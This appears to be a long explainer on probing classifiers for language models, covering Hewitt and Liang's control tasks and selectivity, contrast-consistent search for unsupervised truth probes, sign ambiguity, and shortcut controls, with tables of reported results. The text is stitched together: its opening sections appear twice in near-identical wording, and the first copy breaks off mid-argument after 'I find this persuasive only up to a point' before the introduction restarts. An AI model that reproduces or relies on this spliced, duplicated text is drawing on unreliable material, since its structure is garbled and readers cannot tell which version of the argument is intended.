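# Control tasks, selectivity and description length: telling what a probe learned from what a representation holds

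## What a probe's success can mean, with and without labels

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity carries. The network stays fixed. If the probe learns to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a verb or whether a statement is true, researchers often conclude that the network represents that property. But the probe may instead have learned to compute the property from other information in the network. Since 2019 researchers have devised several tests to separate these two explanations, mostly for probes trained on labelled examples. In 2022 a group at Berkeley and Peking University introduced a probe that is trained without labels and meant to find what a language model believes. It is not obvious which of the older tests apply to it.

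### Activations and probes

A language model splits the sentence "The dogs bark at night" into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long. That list is the activation at that layer, also called the model's representation of the input. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activation for "bark" represents the word's part of speech, which is a verb here but a noun in "The bark of the oak is thick." The researcher collects sentences in which linguists have marked every word's part of speech, runs them through the model, stores the activations, and trains a probe to predict each mark from the activation alone.

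*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without influencing the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review, traces probing to studies from 2015 that classified the vectors of single words.

The simplest common design is the linear probe. For each possible answer it has one weight per number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe puts an extra step in between. It first computes a set of intermediate totals, replaces the negative ones with zero, and only then weighs up the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the two as follows, where h is the activation,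 A, b, W₁ and W₂ are the numbers learned in training, g is the step that zeroes out negatives, and softmax turns totals into probabilities:

- linear probe: softmax(Ah + b)
- MLP probe with one hidden layer: softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), leaving out constant terms

The extra step lets the probe combine numbers in ways that a weighted sum cannot. For example, an MLP probe can learn to predict "verb" when exactly one of two numbers is high, which no linear probe can do.

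The researcher then scores the probe on held-out data, meaning sentences kept out of its training. The score is hard to interpret. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and what to compare it with. He also finds that different studies took good scores as evidence of the representation's quality, of the information's readability, or even of how the model does its own task. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes a high score to mean only that the property can be decoded from the activations. The survey adds that a network can carry information left over from earlier processing that its later layers never use. A probe's accuracy therefore does not show whether the network uses a property.

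### Why accuracy is not enough

Even the claim that the network represents the property needs more support than a probe's accuracy. Hewitt and Liang note that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from an activation that preserves its input without loss. For example, if the activations preserve all of "The dogs bark at night", a large probe could recover the words and then compute the grammatical property itself.

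For language models, the premise about lossless activations is true. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the activations at all positions of one layer. The theorem covers untrained networks with random weights as well as trained ones. So even an untrained network's activations contain the information needed to work out a word's part of speech, and saying that a network represents part of speech must mean more than that its activations contain this information.

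The case for linear probes rests on how hard the information is to read, which the theorem does not address. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion. The raw bytes of the image file hold at least as much information as the picture on the screen, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture. They found the same pattern in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Later layers cannot add information about the input, yet the error of a linear probe fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they report, because training had arranged the information into a form that a weighted sum can read. On this view, a linear probe can do little computation of its own, so its success reflects computation done by the network.

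I find this persuasive only up to a point, and Alain and Bengio's own results show why.

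## What a probe's success can mean, with and without labels

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network, while keeping the network fixed, to find out what information that activity carries. If the probe learns to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a verb or whether a statement is true, researchers often conclude that the network represents that property. But the probe may instead have learned to compute the property from other information in the network. Since 2019 researchers have devised several tests to separate these two explanations, mostly for probes trained on labelled examples. In 2022 a group at Berkeley and Peking University introduced a probe trained without labels, meant to find what a language model believes, and it is not obvious which of the older tests apply to it.

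### Activations and probes

A language model splits the sentence "The dogs bark at night" into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of the model's layers computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long. That list is the activation at that layer, also called the model's representation of the input. A researcher might want to know whether the activation for "bark" represents the word's part of speech. "Bark" is a verb here and a noun in "The bark of the oak is thick." The researcher collects sentences in which linguists have marked every word's part of speech, runs them through the model, stores the activations, and trains a probe to predict each mark from the activation alone.

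*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they take readings without influencing the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, traces the practice slightly further back, to studies from 2015 that classified the vectors of single words.

The simplest common design is the linear probe. For each possible answer it has one weight per number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe puts an extra step in between. It first computes a set of intermediate totals, replaces the negative ones with zero, and only then weighs up the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write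 the two as follows, where h is the activation, A, b, W₁ and W₂ are the numbers learned in training, g is the step that zeroes out negatives, and softmax turns totals into probabilities:

- linear probe: softmax(Ah + b)
- MLP probe with one hidden layer: softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), leaving out constant terms

The extra step lets the probe combine numbers in ways that a weighted sum cannot. For example, an MLP probe can learn to answer "verb" when exactly one of two numbers is high, which no linear probe can do.

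The researcher then scores the probe on held-out sentences, which were not used to train it. This score can be hard to interpret. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and what to compare it with. He also finds that different studies took good scores to show that the representation is of good quality, that the information is readable, or even how the model does its own task. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes a high score to mean only that the property is decodable from the activations. The survey adds that a network can carry information left over from earlier processing that its later layers never use. A probe's accuracy therefore does not show whether the network uses the property.

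### Why accuracy is not enough

A probe's accuracy alone is not enough to show even that the network represents the property. Hewitt and Liang point out that as long as an activation preserves its input without loss, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, if the activations preserve all of "The dogs bark at night", a large probe could recover the words and then work out the grammar on its own.

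The premise that activations are lossless holds for language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the activations at all positions of one layer. The theorem covers untrained networks with random weights as well as trained ones. So even an untrained network contains the information needed to work out a word's part of speech, and when we say a network represents something, we must mean more than that the information is present.

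The theorem doesn't address how hard the information is to read, which is the basis of the case for linear probes. In Alain and Bengio's example, the raw bytes of a lion photograph hold more information than the picture on the screen, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture. They found a similar pattern in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Later layers can't add information about the input, yet a linear probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they report, because the network had rearranged the information into a form that a weighted sum can read. On this view, a linear probe can do little processing itself, so its success reflects processing done by the network.

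The argument has limits, because a linear probe can benefit from features that did not come from training. When Alain and Bengio trained linear probes to recognize handwritten digits from an untrained network, the error still fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers. Weak probes can also miss a property that the network represents, as a linear probe would if no weighted sum could read it.

### A probe trained without labels

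Labels are a problem when the property is truth, because people supply them. They are wrong on questions that people get wrong, and they don't exist for questions that nobody can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies instead on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear yes-or-no question.

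CCS starts from contrast pairs. A contrast pair consists of one question written out twice, once with each possible answer:

- "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- "Are cats mammals? No"

The researcher runs both versions through the language model and stores the activation at the last token of each. These activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference matters here, so Burns and colleagues normalize the "Yes" and "No" groups separately. They subtract the dataset's average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" activations with their own average. They also rescale each group, a step they describe as less essential.

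Suppose that in one position of the activation the word "Yes" contributes 5, the word "No" contributes −5, and a true text adds 1 where a false text subtracts 1. For "Are cats mammals?" the "Yes" and "No" texts then have the values 6 and −6. For "Are cats reptiles?" they have 4 and −4. The "Yes" average is 5 and the "No" average is −5. Subtracting these averages leaves 1 and −1 for the mammal question and −1 and 1 for the reptile question, so only the contribution from truth remains. This works only if the right answers are mixed. If the answer to every question were "Yes", all the "Yes" texts would have the value 6, and the subtraction would remove truth along with the final word. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, but Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that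 outside such datasets nobody knows the balance in advance.

The probe itself is usually linear. It turns each normalized activation into a number between 0 and 1, which Burns and colleagues read as the probability that the text is true. Call this number p⁺ for the "Yes" half and p⁻ for the "No" half. If the numbers are credences, meaning degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, they should sum to one. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

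- consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²
- confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss penalizes pairs whose probabilities do not sum to one. Alone, it would accept a probe that gives 0.5 to everything, and the confidence loss is there to penalize that hedge. The confidence loss alone would accept a probe that gives 0 to everything. To answer a question, the trained probe averages its two estimates that the answer is "Yes", which gives (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)/2, and a result above 0.5 counts as "Yes". Here are four possible outputs for "Are cats mammals?":

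| Output | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Incoherent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| Hedged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Mirror image of the coherent output | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The incoherent output gives a high probability both to cats being mammals and to cats not being mammals, and its loss is more than a hundred times that of the coherent one. Its averaged prediction is still 0.55, so it counts as a correct "Yes". A CCS probe can therefore be accurate on questions where its probabilities contradict each other.

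The confidence loss has a small flaw in that it favours low probabilities for no good reason. The outputs 0.9 and 0.2 miss a sum of one by the same amount as 0.8 and 0.1, but the first pair has a confidence loss of 0.04 and the second 0.01. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrected this with a symmetric version that squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives both pairs a loss of 0.01. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) also uses the symmetric version.

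### Sign ambiguity

The last row of the table shows a more serious limitation. A probe that gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" has the same loss as the coherent probe, although it gets the answer wrong. Across the whole dataset, reversing every weight of a perfectly consistent probe swaps which answers it calls true and false without changing the loss. Because of this sign ambiguity, CCS training can split the answers into two groups but cannot determine which group is the true one.

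Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test set and reported the higher accuracy. That takes labels, though only enough to make one binary choice per test set, and it means that no reported accuracy can fall below 50%. They also described a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false. The group where the probe puts the joined statement is therefore the false group. This method works only if the language model evaluates such compound statements correctly, and later work has mostly used the simpler method of scoring both readings. Canavan and colleagues pick the better reading using test labels, and so does *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) when it reports results for CCS.

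### The original case for CCS

Burns and colleagues argued that a probe trained this way should find truth because truth has a structure that few other features in a language model are likely to share. The loss requires a feature that flips from one half of a pair to the other, as truth does. Both halves of the cat pair mention an animal, so a probe that reads this feature directly gives them the same number and incurs a loss. Burns and colleagues also expected models to have learned something about truth, since it helps with many tasks, including predicting text. They explicitly assumed that a probe trained with labels could succeed on the same activations, which requires that the model can evaluate a statement and does so when it reads it.

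The weak point is the claim that few features satisfy the constraint. Schouten and Bloem observe that any yes-or-no variable should satisfy it. For example, whether a typical person would agree with a text and whether the text matches an opinion stated earlier in the prompt both also flip between "Yes" and "No". Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe achieves the best possible loss.

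The first results were nonetheless encouraging. Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets that covered sentiment, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared CCS with the models' own zero-shot answers, given without worked examples in the prompt and calibrated by shifting the threshold until half of the answers fell on each side. Averaged over five models, CCS scored 71.2%, calibrated zero-shot answers 67.2%, and a linear probe trained with labels 83.7%. The average left out the sixth model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat calibrated zero-shot answers by 12.7 points on T5 but fell 2.2 points below them on RoBERTa.

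Burns and colleagues also trained probes on Amazon product reviews. These averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so they had not merely picked up quirks of one task. In another experiment, they put a list of absurd questions and answers in front of each prompt. For the model UnifiedQA, the accuracy of zero-shot answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A list with correct answers had much the same effect, so the prefix may have confused the model rather than made it give answers it represented as wrong. The two experiments show that CCS can find a direction that correlates with correct answers and does not just copy the output. They don't show that the direction represents truth, because it could instead represent what a sensible reader would answer, which also correlates with correct answers.

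A later method gets correct answers out of a model more often than CCS does. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced this method, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 90.9%, compared with 63.0% for CCS. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 77.0%, compared with 67.0% for CCS.

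### Three ways a successful probe can mislead

A probe may have memorized its training examples. Testing it on held-out sentences catches memorization of whole sentences, but not of individual words, because the same words recur in new sentences. If a probe can identify a word from its activation, it can memorize that "night" is a noun and label it correctly in new sentences. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks, which assign each word a random label, to measure how much a probe can memorize in this way. A CCS probe has no labels to memorize, but it can learn weights that happen to make its outputs on each training pair sum to one and that fail on new pairs.

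A probe may also learn a sound rule and use it to compute a property that the network does not represent. Given "Fifty-one is larger than thirty-eight," a probe might read off the two numbers and compare them itself, and it would be right on held-out sentences as well. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tests for this with classifiers trained only on short runs of letters and words from the text, not on the network's activations. On two datasets of number comparisons, these classifiers reached 97–99% accuracy, so a high probe score there shows little about the network. In predicting a chatbot user's age, gender, education or social status, they reached 92–98%, against 94–98% for published probes that read the chatbot's activations. When Garg trained on number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation, the text classifier fell to chance, at 49%, while published truth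 probes reached 97%. This is good evidence that those probes use something beyond surface wording, though a stronger text classifier might narrow the gap.

The probe may also read a feature that the network represents but the researcher did not intend, even when it is trained with labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes fitted only on cases where the true answer is also the answer that the model's instructions prescribe. Such data cannot show whether a probe reads the truth or the prescribed answer. With labels, the remedy is to add cases where the two differ. CCS uses no labels, so it cannot use this remedy, and when several features satisfy its loss, something else must determine which one the probe reads. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it reads the most prominent feature, meaning one that accounts for much of the variation among the activations. Held-out accuracy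 does not reveal the mistake if the intended and unintended features also coincide in the test data. Restricting the probe or measuring how hard the feature is to extract does not help either, because the wrong feature may be easy to extract.

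## Experiments with random labels: control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can memorize about individual words by training a second probe of the same design on a control task. This task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task, but a probe can learn it only by memorizing words.

### How to build a control task

The construction rests on the difference between a word type, meaning an entry in the vocabulary, and the occurrences of that word in a text. Hewitt and Liang worked with the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists have annotated with 45 different part-of-speech tags. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging takes four steps:

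1. For every word type in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a new probe to predict the random tags from the same activations as before.
4. Score the probe on held-out sentences, where each word keeps its random tag.

Suppose "bark" is randomly assigned the tag "preposition". The probe must then predict "preposition" both in "The dogs bark at night" and in "The bark of the oak is thick". If C(v) is the tag assigned to word type v, the control task maps a sentence x₁, x₂, …, x_T to the tags C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T). The random assignment favours tags that are common in the real data, so that guessing a common tag is about equally accurate on both tasks.

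A control task needs both structure and randomness. Structure means that the word type alone determines the output, so what the probe memorizes in training still applies in new sentences. Randomness means that each word type's output is drawn independently, so no general rule can replace memorization. If all words ending in "-ly" shared one random tag, for example, a probe could learn the tag from the ending. With independent draws, it has to identify each word and recall that word's tag.

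Even a probe that memorized every tag in its training data would have to guess the tags of words that never occurred there, because the tags are random. The best possible accuracy on this task is therefore the share of held-out occurrences whose word type appeared in training, plus whatever correct guesses on the rest add. If 95% of the occurrences are of words seen in training and one guess in ten is right on the others, the ceiling is 95.5%.

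Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that gets 97% of the real tags and 70% of the random ones right has a selectivity of 27 points. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have solved the real task by memorizing words, though not that it did. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what the representation holds.

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for grammatical dependencies. In the real task, the probe must find the word that each word depends on. In "The dogs bark at night", "The" depends on "dogs", and "dogs" depends on "bark". The outputs are positions in the sentence, so a random output such as "ninth word" would make no sense in a sentence of five words. Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assigned each word type one of three rules that work at any length: attach to itself, to the first word or to the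 last word. If "dogs" is assigned the last rule, it attaches to "night" in this sentence and to the final word of any other sentence it appears in.

### How much the probes could memorize

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take a word's context into account. They started with the first layer and trained the probes on up to 39,832 sentences. For part-of-speech tagging, they compared a linear probe with MLP probes that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. For dependencies, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by multiplying the numbers in one word's activation by the numbers in the other's and taking a weighted sum of the products.

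| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

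On part of speech, the one-layer MLP is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe. That advantage could easily come from memorization, since the MLP also correctly predicted the random tags of 92.8% of held-out occurrences. The linear probe memorized less, but it still got 71.2% of the random tags right, with 45 tags to choose from. This weakens the usual defence of linear probes, that they are too simple to learn much on their own.

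The default bilinear probe was less selective than Hewitt and Liang's discussion suggests. They give its selectivity as 16.7 in the text, but their table lists that figure for a version trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs during training. The table lists 6.6 for the default version, which matches the difference between its accuracies on the real and control tasks.

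Individual errors suggest how an MLP may use its extra capacity. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear and ten one-layer MLP probes on part of speech and compared their mistakes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. The Treebank labels it singular, and the linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs combined two separate clues, that the word looks plural and that it belongs to a name, into a category. They did not test this explanation further, but if it is right, the MLPs' answers came partly from the probes' own processing.

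### Limiting the probe

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of reducing the probes' excess capacity. For part of speech, the most effective was to make the probe narrower. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer MLP still reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags, while its accuracy on the random ones fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, so its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. A similar restriction on the linear probe, which forces it to compress each activation into 10 numbers before choosing a tag, raised selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Ten numbers can apparently capture the regularities behind the real tags, but not thousands of arbitrary word–tag pairs.

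Training on fewer sentences also worked for part of speech. The experiments used about a tenth and about a hundredth of the data, on the theory that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorize a vocabulary. For dependencies, smaller training sets lowered accuracy on the real task too much, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better. It raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, although accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. Stopping the training early made little difference for part of speech but helped the MLPs on dependencies.

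Dropout was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, and on MLPs it mostly failed. Hewitt and Liang report these selectivities with 40% dropout:

| Task | Probe | No dropout | 40% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 26.0 | 29.8 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 6.6 | 16.7 |
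| Dependencies | MLP, one hidden layer | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Dependencies | MLP, two hidden layers | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The likely reason is that researchers use dropout to shrink the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on held-out data. Memorized word–tag pairs do not widen that gap, because they also hold in new sentences, so dropout does little to stop a large MLP from memorizing them. Both MLPs were slightly more accurate on the random part-of-speech tags with dropout than without it.

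Selective MLPs were also hard to find. No method worked across a broad range of settings, so Hewitt and Liang picked the most selective settings by hand. They did this on the same development data they used for their reported scores, so the improved figures are best cases. The settings also affect conclusions about ELMo. With default settings, both MLPs beat the bilinear probe on dependencies by more than three points, which Hewitt and Liang take as a sign that a bilinear function cannot read some of ELMo's information about syntax. With the settings chosen for selectivity, the two-layer MLP is ahead by only 1.8 points, and the one-layer MLP is half a point behind. This sensitivity is one reason later researchers measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, on the same tasks.

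### Comparing layers

Researchers often use probes to find where in a network a property is represented. Several studies had found that probes predict part of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated this comparison with control tasks and added a baseline that passes ELMo's word embeddings, which represent words without context, through a context layer with random weights.

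| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy (%) | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP: accuracy (%) | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the first layer than on the second, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity rather than a better representation of grammar. The first layer is closer to the original words, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. For example, "night" is nearly always a noun.

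Hewitt and Liang apply the same reasoning to the untrained baseline. ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than random weights with a linear probe (96.6% against 96.3%), and slightly less accurate with an MLP. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's accuracy on the random tags, which is 75.7% for the untrained layer but only 65.2% for ELMo's second layer. The probe on the second layer reaches similar accuracy with less access to word identity, so it probably relies more on something that ELMo learned from context.

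Between the first layer and the second, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 on the random tags. The whole gain in selectivity therefore comes from word identity becoming harder to read, so it doesn't show that the second layer represents part of speech better. The comparison does show that the first layer's lead in accuracy is too small to establish which layer represents part of speech better. Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective with every probe on both tasks, but on dependencies the bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

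### Random labels for words and random labels for examples

A simpler way to randomize labels is to shuffle them across all the training examples. "Bark" might then be labeled a preposition in one sentence and an adverb in the next. Earlier work had shown that large neural networks can fit even labels like these on their training data. Such an experiment can measure a probe's capacity, but only through its accuracy on the training examples. Shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new examples, so held-out accuracy falls to chance regardless of the probe's size.

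Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) used shuffled labels as a control in *Knowing Before Answering*. They studied language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and trained linear probes to predict whether the documents contain the answer, lack it or contradict each other. Each of their 2,391 questions appears in three versions, one for each label. With the real labels, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.332 across 13 of these models, almost exactly the one third expected from guessing. Huq and colleagues conclude that the probes depend on meaningful labels and do not simply separate arbitrary classes.

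A probe that had memorized every training example would also have scored about one third, so the experiment puts no limit on how much the probe learned itself rather than read from the activations. It is still a useful check for mistakes, because accuracy could have stayed above one third if test examples had slipped into the training set or the scoring procedure had favoured the probe. It also confirms that the real labels are related to the activations in a way that holds for new questions, though the held-out accuracy on the real labels had already shown that.

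In a more informative comparison, Huq and colleagues trained a classifier on weighted word counts from the questions and documents, without any activations. It reached only 0.356, so simple word statistics cannot explain the probes' success.

Random labels for whole word types can fail in the same way if the training and test data have no word types in common. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, with probes that predict how common a word or a short sequence of words is. They scored these probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. No sequence in the test data had occurred in training, so the control probes had nothing useful to memorize and their scores were all negative. Subtracting these negative scores made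 the probes' selectivity higher than their scores on the real task, but this increase isn't evidence that the probes are better.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) did not use control tasks in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, and no word appeared in both the training and the test data. A probe cannot pass such a test by memorizing whole words, so a control task based on words would have added little. But the split doesn't exclude every shortcut. Words with three e's tend to be longer than words with none, so a probe could beat chance using word length alone.

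### Does the control score measure the probe?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where control tasks and another common test gave opposite results. They wanted a probe that learns as little as possible on its own, so they put 200 artificial tokens in front of each sentence and trained only these to make the language model GPT-2 itself output the right tag, without a separate classifier. They compared this prompting probe with a linear probe and an MLP, both on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

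| Probe | Trained GPT-2: real tags (%) | Trained GPT-2: random tags (%) | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: real tags (%) | Random GPT-2: random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prompting probe has the worst selectivity of the three. But on the random network it got only 13.14% of the real tags right, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself. Li and colleagues trace this conflict to the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. If that were true, a probe would learn random tags equally well from any network. All three probes learned them far less well from the random network, so control accuracy also depends on the network.

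This is correct, but it is consistent with how control tasks work. The network cannot contain the random tags, so the probe has to learn them, and to do that it needs the network's information about which word is which. Selectivity therefore describes a probe together with the activations it reads. Hewitt and Liang make a similar point when they compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill.

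On this understanding, the 74.48% still counts against the prompting probe, since it shows that the artificial tokens can store many arbitrary word–tag pairs when used with a trained GPT-2. The poor result on the random network does not change this, because the artificial tokens work by steering what GPT-2 already does, and a random network has no useful behaviour to steer. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

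The objection carries more weight when researchers compare selectivity across layers or networks, because a difference may then reflect only how easy the words are to identify. Random networks don't provide a consistent baseline either. The untrained baseline for ELMo made words easier to identify than the trained layers did, while the random GPT-2 made them much harder. The ELMo baseline kept the model's word embeddings, whereas Li and colleagues randomized everything. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that even a random GPT-2 almost surely preserves its input, so the low scores there mean that the words were hard to read, not missing. Control functions, which were proposed later, change the representation instead of the labels.

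### Negative selectivity

A control task can also be easier than the real one. Wang and colleagues measured selectivity at 19 points in the training of two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Two of their tasks concerned sentence structure. In one, the probe predicted how far a word is from the word it depends on, and in the other, how many dependency steps separate it from the root of the sentence, usually the main verb. On both tasks, the linear probes had negative selectivity in both models at every point, meaning that they learned the random labels better than the real ones.

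Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a linear probe can easily read word identity from these models, and the random labels depend only on word identity. The real labels depend on context. In "The dogs bark", the word "dogs" is one step from the main verb. In "The man who fed the dogs left", it is three steps away, because "dogs" depends on "fed", "fed" on "man" and "man" on "left". A random label for "dogs" would be the same in both sentences.

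So negative selectivity shows that the probe could have memorized a lot, but not that the network fails to represent the property. The memorization would matter only if memorizing words helped with the real task. It should help rather little with predicting the number of steps to the main verb, since the same word can be at almost any distance. Selectivity still subtracts the full control score, so the largest penalties can fall on the properties that word identity explains least.

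Wang and colleagues still tracked selectivity during training, where a constant penalty does little harm. Selectivity rose steadily even on the two tasks with negative values. The control scores hardly changed, so on many tasks the selectivity curve was nearly the accuracy curve shifted downwards. The researchers advise caution about their conclusions wherever selectivity is negative.

Researchers can also measure directly how well word identity alone predicts the answer on the real task. Wang and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement, where a probe reads the text before a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. They chose sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb should be plural although "cabinet" is singular. A rule that looked only at the last token before the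 verb and gave the answer that most often followed it in training was right 84.7% of the time. Always giving the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time. The probe on Pythia-410M reached about 93%, so the last token alone could account for all but about eight points of its score. A control task with random labels could not have shown this, because it measures how much a probe can memorize, not how well the memorized words predict the real labels.

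### Controls for other shortcuts

Probes can use shortcuts other than word identity. In Nadaf (2026), *Steerable but Not Decodable*, one task was to name an object's typical colour, and a probe's answer counted as correct if the right colour was among its ten highest-scoring tokens. In six cases an MLP probe scored above 0.82. Because there are so few common colours, a probe can do well on such a test by listing the most frequent ones for every object. This strategy works just as well on random labels with the same frequencies, so a control task can detect it. Nadaf used a control task modelled on Hewitt and Liang's and rejected all six results.

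Other shortcuts require a new design. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as the models wrote out their reasoning before answering a question. They took the activation at each token of this reasoning and copied it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. Only some of the copied activations led to the right answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas then trained linear probes to predict from an activation alone whether copying it would lead to the right answer.

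They scored the probes by how often a randomly chosen successful activation gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over 25 tasks, the probes reached 0.84 on LLaMA and 0.80 on Qwen. However, activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score above 0.5 just by detecting how far along the reasoning an activation comes from.

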